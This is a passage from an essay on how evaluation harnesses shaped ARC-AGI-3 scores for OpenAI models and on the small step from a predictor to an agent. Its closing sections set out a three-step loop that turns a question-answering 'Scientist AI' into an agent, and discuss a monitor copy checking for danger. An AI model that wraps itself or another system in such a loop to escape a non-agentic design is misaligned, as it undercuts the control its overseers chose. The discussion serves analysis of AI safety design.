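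Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

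The harness can determine a system's measured result. Anyone who saw only Astra's Standard score at low effort would have thought it was bad at these games. This is a good reason to report the harness with every score, as ARC Prize now plans to do.

This doesn't show that the wrapper supplies the intelligence, because the extra memory in the Provider Adapter holds the model's own reasoning and a condensed record of what it has seen and done. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it puts them in a situation they were not trained for. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and if a treatment restored their memory, we would still attribute the skill to the person.

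Comparing models in the same harness supports this. Many news reports contrasted Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the change from Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8 to 62.7. Switching harnesses added another 36 points for Astra at maximum effort. TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because the high score needed both the model and the harness. At low effort, switching harnesses added 80 points, so the relative contributions of the model and the harness depend on the effort setting.

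We also can't tell from these results how well a pure predictor would do. Both harnesses contain a loop, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. None of these comparisons tested Astra's base model in the same loop.

They do bear on where exploration comes from. The Provider Adapter preserves and condenses information, and nothing in its description resembles AIQI's random actions or an exploration bonus, so Astra itself chose what to try. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with this harness at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The model had acquired during training whatever it needed to explore these games well, although we can't tell whether that came from text or from RL.

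ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote compact notes on the positions of objects, the rules and the next steps of its plan. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze game, added models of the guards and patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Defenders of induction can cite the models as evidence for their view, while defenders of agents can cite the planning. But the games have fixed rules and no randomness, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

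### How small is the step from predictor to agent?

Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn even Scientist AI into an agent:

1. Ask the system what one should do to achieve a goal.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

A programmer could write this loop in an afternoon. In terms of code, the step from predictor to agent is tiny.

Whether the loop makes a good agent depends on what the predictor can do. If it predicts what a typical person would do next, the loop will act like a typical person. If it predicts the total reward for each action, it has to allow for its own later actions. If it is asked which plan would work, it has to do the planning or have learned from someone who did. The loop doesn't solve any of these problems, and it works well with a model like Astra because of years of earlier research on training.

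This partly supports the induction-first side. Özkural said that what has to be added to a predictor is simple, and a wrapper that mostly provides memory is simple. But the model inside the wrapper had already learned from the results of its own attempts, so much of the work on agents may have moved from the wrapper into the training. The system's success is therefore weak evidence that such work distracts from induction.

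The small step weakens the agent-first claim that designers must build general AI as an agent from the start. They could build a system that answers questions and add a loop later, or never. It also makes it harder to keep a general AI from becoming an agent. Anyone with enough access could add the loop, and many people would want to, for the reasons of speed that Gwern gives. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user might do this deliberately or by accident. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger, and they add that technical safeguards will not be enough without laws and international treaties.
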